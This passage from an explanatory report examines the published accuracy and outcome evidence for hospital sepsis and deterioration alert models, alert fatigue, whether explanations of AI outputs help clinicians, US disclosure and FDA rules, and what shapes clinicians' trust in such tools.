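| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

At the same sensitivity, version 1's positive predictive value ranged from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had a higher positive predictive value than Michigan, despite having less than half its sepsis rate, because the model's specificity was much higher there. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients, which is one reason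 to validate the model locally.

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 as a silent trial at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, recording scores for 198,494 visits without showing them to clinicians. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all visits. Of the flagged visits, 11.4% involved sepsis, a share known as the positive predictive value. Raising the threshold reduced false alerts, but the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores few patients reached. It was also lower under two other definitions of sepsis, at 6.8% with Medicare's and 5.9% with the CDC's.

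These figures count each patient once, however often the software flags them. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so staff may see several alerts for one patient. When Wong and colleagues counted individual predictions, they found that staff would need to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. In Boston data, Tuttle and colleagues found 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted patients and 24 when they counted predictions. A hospital that quotes the per-patient figure can therefore understate how many false alerts its nurses see.

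Version 2 seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions. In the silent trial, its AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores recorded after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate order. In the four-system study, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before any of these orders. Among the sepsis patients the model flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician's first order, depending on the system.

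Clinicians in the four-system study could see the alerts, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small. They also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A triage nurse cannot expect useful warnings about such patients.

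Neither study measured whether version 2 saves lives. A version 2 alert is a better reason to check on a patient than a version 1 alert was, but by most of these figures, most alerts are still for patients who don't have sepsis.

### Tools with evidence of fewer deaths

Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, argued that two new studies strongly suggested sepsis algorithms might be ready for "prime time". Researchers have published outcome studies of four tools that predict sepsis or general deterioration. Judging these studies requires knowing who the comparison patients were, because patients whose doctors respond quickly to an alert may differ in other ways from those whose doctors do not.

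Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins University, at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick patients were and how they presented, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. All these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow ones. Doctors may confirm an alert sooner when the case is clear and easy to treat, or when the ward is calm and everyone is getting better care. They may respond more slowly when another emergency hides the sepsis. The adjustment cannot account for all such differences, because health records do not capture everything that makes a doctor hesitate. The study gives good reason to think that acting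 on these alerts helps, but it does not show how much of the difference the software caused.

COMPOSER is a sepsis prediction model from the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared sepsis patients in two emergency departments before and after the hospitals switched on COMPOSER's alerts to nurses. In-hospital deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative fall of about 17%, and more patients received the recommended set of treatments. The researchers counted patients whether or not anyone responded promptly to the alerts, which avoids the main weakness of the TREWS comparison. But other things that changed at the same time could have contributed to the fall in deaths, for example staffing, the mix of infections or a campaign to improve sepsis care.

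Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor predicts general deterioration rather than sepsis alone. It analyses each patient's record every hour and sends its warnings to a remote team of nurses, who decide with the ward how to respond. Fox's *Nurses have a deep distrust of AI* reports Kaiser vice president Daniel Yang's claim that the program saves about 500 lives a year across 21 hospitals in Northern California. Nurses protested against Kaiser's use of AI in San Francisco the same spring, and their national union argues that such tools often miss patients who are getting worse.

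The published evidence for Kaiser's claim is fairly strong, though not randomised. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) used the program's staged introduction at 19 Kaiser hospitals to compare patients who reached the alert threshold where the program was running with patients who reached it where the program had not yet started and no one saw an alert. After adjustment, the first group was 16% less likely to die within 30 days. That figure includes patients whose clinicians responded slowly to the alert. Other improvements in care over those years could account for part of the difference. The study also measured the effect of the whole program, including the remote nurses and the agreed responses on the ward, so a hospital that bought only a similar model should not expect the same benefit.

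CONCERN, the Columbia University model that scores patients by how nurses monitor them, has been tested in a large randomised trial. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and at unusual times, and the timing of those entries is in the record before the patient's vital signs change much. CONCERN therefore deliberately uses clinicians' suspicions. This was a fault in Epic's version 1, because an alert based on a doctor's own antibiotic order gives that doctor no new information. It can help in CONCERN because the doctor may not know that the nurse has been in the room four times since midnight. CONCERN shows the whole team whether the patient's risk is low, medium or high.

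*Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) summarises the trial, which ran in four hospitals from October 2020 to October 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units, with 60,893 patients, to use CONCERN or continue usual care. Patients on the CONCERN units had a 35.6% lower risk of death, a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis and stays more than half a day shorter than patients on the usual-care units. The analysis counted every patient on a unit, however staff responded to the score, so the difference could not come from selecting patients whose staff responded promptly.

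That is the strongest design of the four, but some caution is sensible. With 37 units on each side, chance differences between units matter more than you would expect from the number of patients. Staff knew which units had the tool and may have watched patients more closely for that reason. The trial left out patients with orders not to resuscitate and those who spent 12 hours or less on a unit. Rossetti, who led the work, is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology. A 35.6% reduction in the risk of death is large for a display that does not itself treat patients, and I would want another team to repeat the trial before expecting a similar reduction elsewhere.

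### Alert fatigue

Each false alarm interrupts other work and makes the nurse expect that the next alert will probably be false too. Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts after many that needed no action. If 12% of alerts are right, as in the 2021 Michigan test, and each alert is independent of the last, a nurse has a 28% chance of seeing ten in a row with no case of sepsis. After such a run, it is natural to finish giving another patient's medication before answering the eleventh alert, even though it is as likely to be real as the others were.

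In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017), primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. These were clinic reminders rather than sepsis alerts, and declining a repeated reminder is sometimes correct, so we can't infer from the lower acceptance how much harm resulted.

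Clinicians sometimes keep responding to alerts. In another study of TREWS, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that a physician or other senior clinician evaluated 89% of its alerts over two years at five hospitals, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Enough alerts seem to have been useful to keep clinicians checking them, though the study cannot separate this effect from the effects of training or of the hospitals' interest in a system they had helped to develop.

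The number of alerts can also rise without any change to the software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted Epic alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. From three weeks before that patient to three weeks after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but the number of alerts a day rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the alerts may have identified people in real danger. Michigan nurses still reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. Even a correct alert can be a burden when no one is free to respond, or when the protocol was written for bacterial sepsis and the patient has a virus.

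Many hospitals try to reduce the burden by silencing further alerts for some hours after one has fired. Wong and colleagues (2026) estimated that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but it does not make the remaining ones more accurate. It can also block a correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the model's AUROC for individual predictions dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that false alarms soon after admission silenced the software just as some patients were developing sepsis.

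Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser nurse in Modesto, estimates that about half of the remote team's alerts are false. That would make their positive predictive value about 50%, roughly twice the best result for Epic's version 2. But this is one nurse's impression, and he may count an alert as false when the patient improved because somebody came. The remote team should also have already removed some false alerts. Kaiser told Scientific American that it tests its monitoring systems rigorously and monitors them continuously, but the statement reported by the magazine did not include a rate of false alerts.

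Mitchell's complaint and Kaiser's estimate of 500 lives a year could both be correct. Visiting two patients to find one who is deteriorating is a good use of a nurse's time on most days. But Kaiser's figure is an average over 21 hospitals, so it doesn't measure what happens on a night when Mitchell has to leave a high-risk patient to answer an alert about someone else.

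## Why the outputs are opaque and whether explanations help

Nurses who answer a sepsis alert often can't see why the patient's score went up, which makes it harder to tell a true alert from a false one. Researchers call a tool opaque when its users can't see why it gave an output. Experiments on whether adding an explanation helps have had mixed results, and in some of them clinicians became more willing to follow wrong advice.

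### Where the opacity comes from

An output can be opaque because the vendor keeps the model secret, because the model is too complex for anyone to follow, or because the hospital has not told ward staff what it knows about the tool. One tool can have all three problems, but each needs a different remedy.

Vendors can fix opacity that comes from secrecy by publishing how their tools work. The University of Michigan researchers who tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model described it as a type of logistic regression, so people could have read the formula if Epic had published it. Without the formula, most outsiders could not check which measurements the model used and how much each counted. Testing can make up for some of the secrecy, because researchers need only the scores and the patients' outcomes to measure accuracy.

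Disclosure helps much less when the model is complex. Even if Epic published every decision tree in version 2, a nurse could not work through them at the bedside. The developer can instead build a simpler model, or add a program that estimates which measurements mattered most for each patient. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues for the simpler model, because an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be as complex as the model itself. Any explanation short enough to read must therefore be wrong some of the time.

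When a tool is opaque because staff have not been told enough about it, the remedy is for the hospital to answer their questions. Before UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton chest sensor, nurses asked how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts and how well it would work on different body types. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers. The response time was the hospital's decision, so managers could have set it in a written policy. Answering the question about body types required test results from the vendor or from the hospital's own patients, and perhaps nobody had any.

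Managers told the nurses that the sensor could help detect hemorrhagic strokes early. Beebe objected that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in such a stroke. Earlier signs include slurred speech and difficulty waking the patient, and the sensor measured neither. She could argue this without knowing anything about the algorithm because she knew what the sensor measured and what it was supposed to detect.

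### How software explains one patient's score

The usual way to explain a complex model's score is feature attribution, which divides the score among the measurements that went into it. Suppose a sepsis model uses only pulse and temperature, and it gives a patient with a fast pulse and a fever a score of 30%. The software first chooses a comparison, here a patient with a normal pulse and temperature, who scores 4%. It then divides the other 26 percentage points between pulse and temperature.

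Next, the software changes one measurement at a time and runs the model again.

| Pulse | Temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 4% |
| Fast | Normal | 10% |
| Normal | Fever | 12% |
| Fast | Fever | 30% |

The effect of the fast pulse depends on when the software adds it. If it adds the pulse first, the score rises from 4% to 10%, or 6 points. If it adds the pulse after the fever, the score rises from 12% to 30%, or 18 points. The software takes the average:

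pulse = ½ × (6 + 18) = 12 points

fever = ½ × (8 + 20) = 14 points

Together these make up the 26 points. The nurse's screen might show two bars, with fever slightly longer than pulse.

These averages are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, in a method called SHAP. With more measurements, the calculation averages over every order in which the software could add them. Two measurements give four combinations to test, but 100 give about 10³⁰, so the software tests a sample of them or uses shortcuts suited to the type of model.

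For models that analyse images, the software can similarly produce a heat map, which colours the areas of the picture that most affected the output.

An attribution describes how the model behaves, which may have little to do with why the patient is ill. Because version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, an accurate attribution could list "antibiotics ordered" as a main reason for a high score. Antibiotics do not cause sepsis, and cancelling the order would lower the score without making the patient safer.

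The numbers also depend on the comparison patient. If the software compares the same patient with someone who also has a fever and scores 12%, the fever contributes nothing and the pulse contributes the entire 18-point difference. Both explanations are correct, but they use different comparison patients, and the nurse's screen may not show which one the software used.

An attribution also leaves out anything the model was not built to predict. An explanation of the alert for Adam Hart's dialysis patient might have listed low blood pressure as the top factor, but it would not have shown the charge nurse that giving fluids could harm the patient.

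Language models explain their outputs in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a bar chart. But the model generates these explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they may not match how it arrived at the answer.

### Must clinicians understand a tool to rely on it?

Kundu (2021) gave one answer in the title of a short article, *AI in medicine must be explainable*. The argument for this view can be set out in four steps:

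1. A clinician who acts on an output has to answer for the decision.
2. To answer for a decision, a clinician must be able to give reasons for it, and to notice when those reasons do not apply to a particular patient.
3. An unexplained score gives the clinician no reasons and no way to notice.
4. So clinicians should not act on unexplained scores.

Beebe seems to have meant something like the second step when she told Scientific American, "To understand something, I have to know why."

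In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors can have good reason to use a treatment without knowing how it works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies mood, but they could justify prescribing both drugs because patients who took them did better. Other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London argued that patients could be worse off if hospitals insist on explanations and have to accept a less accurate model to get them.

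In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) disputed the third step. They argued that evidence of an algorithm's reliability is a reason to believe its output, even when nobody can follow the calculation. Such evidence includes how the developers checked the algorithm, whether its results hold up when conditions change, how it has performed in earlier use, and what experts know about the subject. But they did not think a reliable output was enough to justify treatment, because a clinician still has to consider what would be best for the patient, as Hart did.

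In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the more practical objection that available explanations do not give clinicians the understanding that the first argument calls for. A heat map may highlight part of a lung on a chest X-ray, but the radiologist still has to guess whether the model responded to a cloudy patch there or to something harmless, such as the edge of the heart. People tend to assume that it responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues thought explanations could help developers find faults, but recommended thorough testing as the better way to protect patients.

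The comparison with drugs is only partly convincing. Drug trials usually measure whether patients do better, but most tests of sepsis models have measured only whether the model identified the right patients. CONCERN, the Columbia model, comes closer to London's standard because its randomised trial counted deaths. The accuracy of Epic's version 2 also varies between hospitals, so good results at one are weaker evidence about the next than they would be for a drug, which is chemically the same everywhere.

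A model that is right about most patients can still be consistently wrong about those with leukemia or kidney failure. Drug labels address a similar problem by listing patients who should not take the drug, and doctors can often use that list without knowing the mechanism. A hospital could likewise tell nurses which patients an alert is unreliable for. It would need to test the model separately on those patients, but not to explain individual scores.

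Scientific American reports that Suchi Saria, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist whose group developed the TREWS sepsis alert, thinks an AI model should work like a well-trained member of the team and that people won't use one that is unintelligible or disruptive. On this view, an alert should name the signals that triggered it as well as give a score. Saria also founded Bayesian Health, which sells clinical AI, so she has a commercial interest in the question, although her argument does not depend on that interest.

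Her prediction that people won't use an unintelligible tool is true only where they have a choice, and Elven Mitchell's colleagues at Kaiser Permanente do not have one. A better reason for naming the signals is that clinicians can check them without knowing how the model combined its inputs. If the alert lists a rising pulse, the nurse can take the pulse again, look for a loose sensor, or ask whether the patient has just walked to the bathroom. If it lists an abnormal white cell count in a patient with leukemia, the doctor can consider whether the cancer explains the result.

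This is much easier for the software to provide than a full account of its reasoning, and it would have addressed Beebe's complaint that the BioButton's alerts were vague. But an alert can be false even when a nurse confirms that every listed signal is real, since many patients without sepsis have a fast pulse and a fever. Confirming the signals may even make the nurse more certain that the alert is right. Experiments could test whether this happens often.

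### What happened when researchers tested explanations

The best-known experiment, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether an explanation would help clinicians notice that a model was biased. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Each judged whether patients in up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the model's predictions with explanations, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

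Without any help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. On other cases, a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.2-point difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The biased model's explanations should have exposed its bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted information irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had what they needed to reject the prediction, yet most of the damage from the biased model remained. They may not have understood the heat maps, or may not have looked at them closely, and the experiment cannot separate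 these possibilities. It was also a survey about written cases, so the clinicians had no patient to examine.

The effect of explanations on clinicians varies between studies, so one experiment cannot settle it. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nineteen tested some kind of explanation, and 13 of those compared clinicians' performance with explained and unexplained tools. Performance with the explained tool was better in five, worse in two, and not clearly different in six.

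The results for trust were just as mixed. Trust-related attitudes rose in four studies, fell in three and did not change in three. The review's abstract states more simply that explanations increased trust, which is a generous reading of those counts. In two of the three studies where trust fell, the software was explaining wrong advice, so the clinicians were right to trust it less.

In three studies, clinicians accepted wrong recommendations more often when the tool explained them. Two of the three still found better performance overall, which can happen when the tool is usually right. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and adding explanations raises the share of right advice that clinicians accept from 70% to 80% and the share of wrong advice they accept from 30% to 50%. They would then get 8 more cases right and 4 more wrong, a net gain of 4. If the tool were right in only 60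 cases, they would get 6 more right and 8 more wrong, a net loss of 2.

With these figures, explanations help only if the tool is right more than two thirds of the time. Most alerts from Epic's version 2 are false, so an explanation that made every alert more convincing could do more harm than good on a ward, particularly if nurses started treatment instead of checking the patient. Explanations are more useful when they make correct advice convincing and wrong advice look doubtful. Jackson and colleagues call the result appropriate trust, and recommend that researchers aim for it rather than for more trust.

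Some studies could not have detected whether explanations make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice, as its authors acknowledge. If all the advice is correct, anything that makes clinicians follow it more often will look like an improvement.

The type of explanation matters somewhat. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations of a patient's result worked better than general information about the model. Two studies compared ways of explaining a patient's result and found no difference in performance. Heat maps have a particularly weak record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5%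 of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

These findings may not apply directly to nurses and sepsis alerts. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, most involved images or video, only three included nurses, and only two took place in real clinical settings. The review also counts large and small studies equally, and a study that found "no effect" may have been too small to detect one.

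Written explanations from language models are newer and may work differently. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's answer without an explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the answer.

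That is the most encouraging result so far, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the explanation, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right that way, compared with 15 when it gave only the answer. The 7.2-point advantage over 20 cases is about one and a half cases per radiologist, so one extra correct answer from the AI could account for a good part of it. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. They point out that this excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

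Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong answers give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the answers that came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those in the answer-only format. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice in 80% of such cases. GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so these comparisons are rough. Still, the list seems to have discouraged doubt, when alternatives ought to encourage it. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot.

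### What vendors have to disclose

In the United States, the main rule against secrecy applied to health record software certified by a federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals must use certified software to take part in Medicare's programme for sharing records. From January 2025, the rule, known as HTI-1, required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

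ONC has withdrawn these requirements. It proposed the change in December 2025 and published the final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), or HTI-5, in October 2026. The agency dropped many of its other proposals after objections and removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, but it kept the change to AI disclosure. The source attributes and risk management requirements both end on December 28, 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

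The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC's grounds for proposing to abolish the disclosures included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In the final rule, according to National Law Review, ONC also relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Those reports are plausible, since a nurse with six patients is unlikely to have time to read 31 facts about a sepsis model. But low use by clinicians is a weak reason to abolish the disclosures, because the hospital staff who choose a tool and set its threshold need to know which patients the developer tested it on.

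TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association similarly asked ONC to leave the decision-support requirements as they were. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new transparency requirements.

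Vendors may still disclose the same facts voluntarily, and a hospital can demand them in its contract. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their agreements for this reason. A large hospital system can probably insist on disclosure, but a small rural hospital that gets its models with its record software has less bargaining power and fewer people who could interpret what the vendor discloses.

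Removing the source attributes does not change the alerts nurses see, because the attributes never explained individual scores, but it may affect what the hospital can tell nurses about the tool.

### The FDA's independent review test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether clinicians can check a recommendation for themselves when it decides which software needs its review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so does not need FDA review, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

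The FDA's 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, said that developers should meet the fourth condition by providing information including a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and its test results, along with relevant facts about the patient, such as missing data. The agency regarded software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device, partly because clinicians may not have time to review this information in an emergency.

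The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It said it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the 2022 version, the FDA had expected such software to offer a choice. The requirement for independent review remains.

A tool that fails the test counts as a device and may need the FDA's authorisation, so an opaque product can still reach hospitals if its developer shows that it is safe and effective. In effect, Congress accepted either an output that clinicians can check or one that a regulator has reviewed, which gives both sides of the dispute over explanations part of what they want.

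The first route's weakness is that it depends on what clinicians can check, whether or not they do. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could see that the biased model was using irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and they were not dealing with an emergency, but most of the loss in accuracy still occurred. A developer could therefore meet the FDA's condition with a clear and honest explanation that protects very few patients from a bad recommendation.

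## What leads clinicians to accept or reject a tool

Most researchers who study why clinicians accept or reject AI ask them for their reasons. Clinicians say fairly consistently that they want accurate tools that fit their work, evidence from patients like their own, and a say in what the hospital adopts. It is harder to tell which of these reasons affect what they do. Clinicians at one hospital came to trust a sepsis alert even though many of them misunderstood how it worked. Nurses at another distrusted a chest sensor because of concerns that a better explanation would not have resolved.

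### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. They sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of use. Learned trust comes from what a person already knows about the system, including its reputation and its performance so far. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, includes age and culture among the influences on dispositional trust, and the type of task among those on situational trust.

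Two nurses may be slow to respond to the same sepsis alert for different reasons. One has always been wary of software, and the hospital can do little about that. The other usually trusts it, but she has an unstable patient in the next bed and remembers that last night's alert was wrong. The hospital can give her enough help to leave the bedside and tell her how often the alert has been right over the past year.

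Surveys of trust are hard to compare because researchers do not agree on what they are measuring. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that only 15 defined trust, no two of them in the same way.

### Trust when the patient is very sick

The clearest recent evidence on situational trust comes from a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care units and emergency departments. In early 2025, Darla, Miltz and colleagues asked them whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient (*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 2026).

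| Patient | Clinicians who would trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 of 57 (75%) |
| Getting worse, on a ward | 27 of 57 (47%) |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 of 57 (44%) |
| In the emergency department, cause not yet clear | 25 of 57 (44%) |

Clinicians trusted the tool much less for the other three patients than for the stable one, but the differences among those three were small enough to be due to chance. Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals test a gradual approach, starting with less sick patients and moving to sicker ones as clinicians gain confidence.

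Trying a warning system on stable patients first might lead staff to distrust it before it reaches the patients it could help most. Sepsis and sudden deterioration are rarer among stable patients, so a larger share of the system's alerts would be false. A tool for reading X-rays or choosing between antibiotics would not necessarily have this problem.

In another part of the study, Darla and colleagues took five doctors and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) through the care of a man in septic shock. The five were sceptical of AI advice on the first fluids and antibiotics, for which they already had protocols, but more open to it on later, harder questions, such as which vasopressor to use or whether to add steroids. This also complicates the idea that clinicians want AI for the easier cases. Five people can't establish a pattern, but perhaps clinicians want help when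 they are unsure what to do, even if the patient is very sick.

The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians, six of them nurses, and showed them pairs of mock alerts about intravenous fluid. In one pair, the first alert proposed replacing saline with another fluid and had buttons to accept or reject the change. In the second, the software had already changed the order, and the clinician had to cancel the change to reject it. Ten of the 11 preferred the first design, which the researchers call opt-in. The result shows that these clinicians did not want software to change orders by default. Both alerts appeared on the screen, so the comparison did not test whether clinicians wanted alerts to stay hidden until someone opened them.

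Eight of the 11 clinicians preferred an alert that did not mention AI. An intensive care physician said people were burnt out by the term, and a nurse said that seeing it on every recommendation could make her trust them less. Dropping the label might make an alert more acceptable, but it would also hide the use of AI from clinicians and patients, who may reasonably expect to be told.

These preferences are weak evidence about how people would treat a real alert. The sample was small and self-selected, everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and the two versions often differed in several ways at once. The designs came from PRECISE, a trial of software that prompts clinicians to change the fluid they have ordered for some infected patients. Several of the researchers are also investigators in that trial, which they acknowledge could have led them to present such tools too favourably. They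 also warn that the alerts clinicians prefer may not work best, because busy staff can overlook an optional prompt.

### How users of a sepsis alert came to trust it

Learned trust is easier to study where clinicians have used a tool for some time. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert, at a 285-bed community hospital. By the time of the interviews, in 2018 and 2019, TREWS had been running for about a year in the emergency department and for at least six months on the wards.

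None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the model. Some thought that, like the hospital's previous alert, it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, but it had learned combinations of warning signs from past patients. They still used it, and said that knowing how it had reached a particular result would not change their decision. Few had time to look at the screen that showed which measurements mattered most.

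The clinicians learned what to expect from TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients. They compared it with the old sepsis alert, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after someone had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. They also heard colleagues or department heads recommend TREWS, read about how its developers had tested it, and questioned the developers in training sessions.

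Explanations may matter more to clinicians deciding whether to try a tool than to those who have often seen it work. This could be why the interviews seem to conflict with the Emory survey, in which 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding AI outputs increases their trust. Most of the clinicians surveyed had never used AI in their practice, so they could not judge it from their own experience.

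TREWS alerts were also easy to check. After clinicians gave feedback, the developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so whoever answered it could usually find something wrong at the bedside. An earlier warning would have left more time for treatment, but clinicians might have examined a patient who looked well and concluded that the software was wrong. Clinicians told Henry and colleagues that evidence from a clinical trial might persuade them to act before any symptoms appeared, as might the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

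The finding that trust grew with use depends on what clinicians at one hospital remembered in interviews. The research team included TREWS's developers, and the paper lists an affiliation with Bayesian Health, the company Suchi Saria founded, so clinicians may have been politer about the tool than they would have been to strangers. But clinicians at five hospitals continued to answer most TREWS alerts, which suggests that politeness doesn't fully explain the trust they reported.

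### Evidence, errors and fit with the work

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies and groups what influences trust into eight themes, including transparency, training, reliability and control over the tool. Sixteen of the studies were purely qualitative, and most of the rest also relied on what clinicians said. The review is therefore a good guide to the reasons clinicians give, but it can't show which reasons affect their behaviour most.

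Clinicians often ask for evidence from their own hospital or from patients like theirs. One emergency physician in Henry and colleagues' study would want to know whether a tool had been tested on patients like those in the department. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar requests from 22 health professionals, who also wanted their institution to endorse the tool and settle who would be accountable for mistakes. For *Is accuracy enough?* (2026), Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues surveyed 64 staff at Norwegian laboratories that test nerve and brain function. 61% said they would trust an AI system more if it had been trained on Norwegian data, compared with 34% for European data and 6% for data from elsewhere.

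Clinicians' preference for tools trained on local data is sensible, because the accuracy of Epic's second sepsis model varied widely between health systems. But training on local data does not replace local testing. A hospital could train a model on its own patients and still get poor results, or find that a model from another country worked well. Clinicians who rely on where the data came from, without asking for the test results, could trust the wrong tool.

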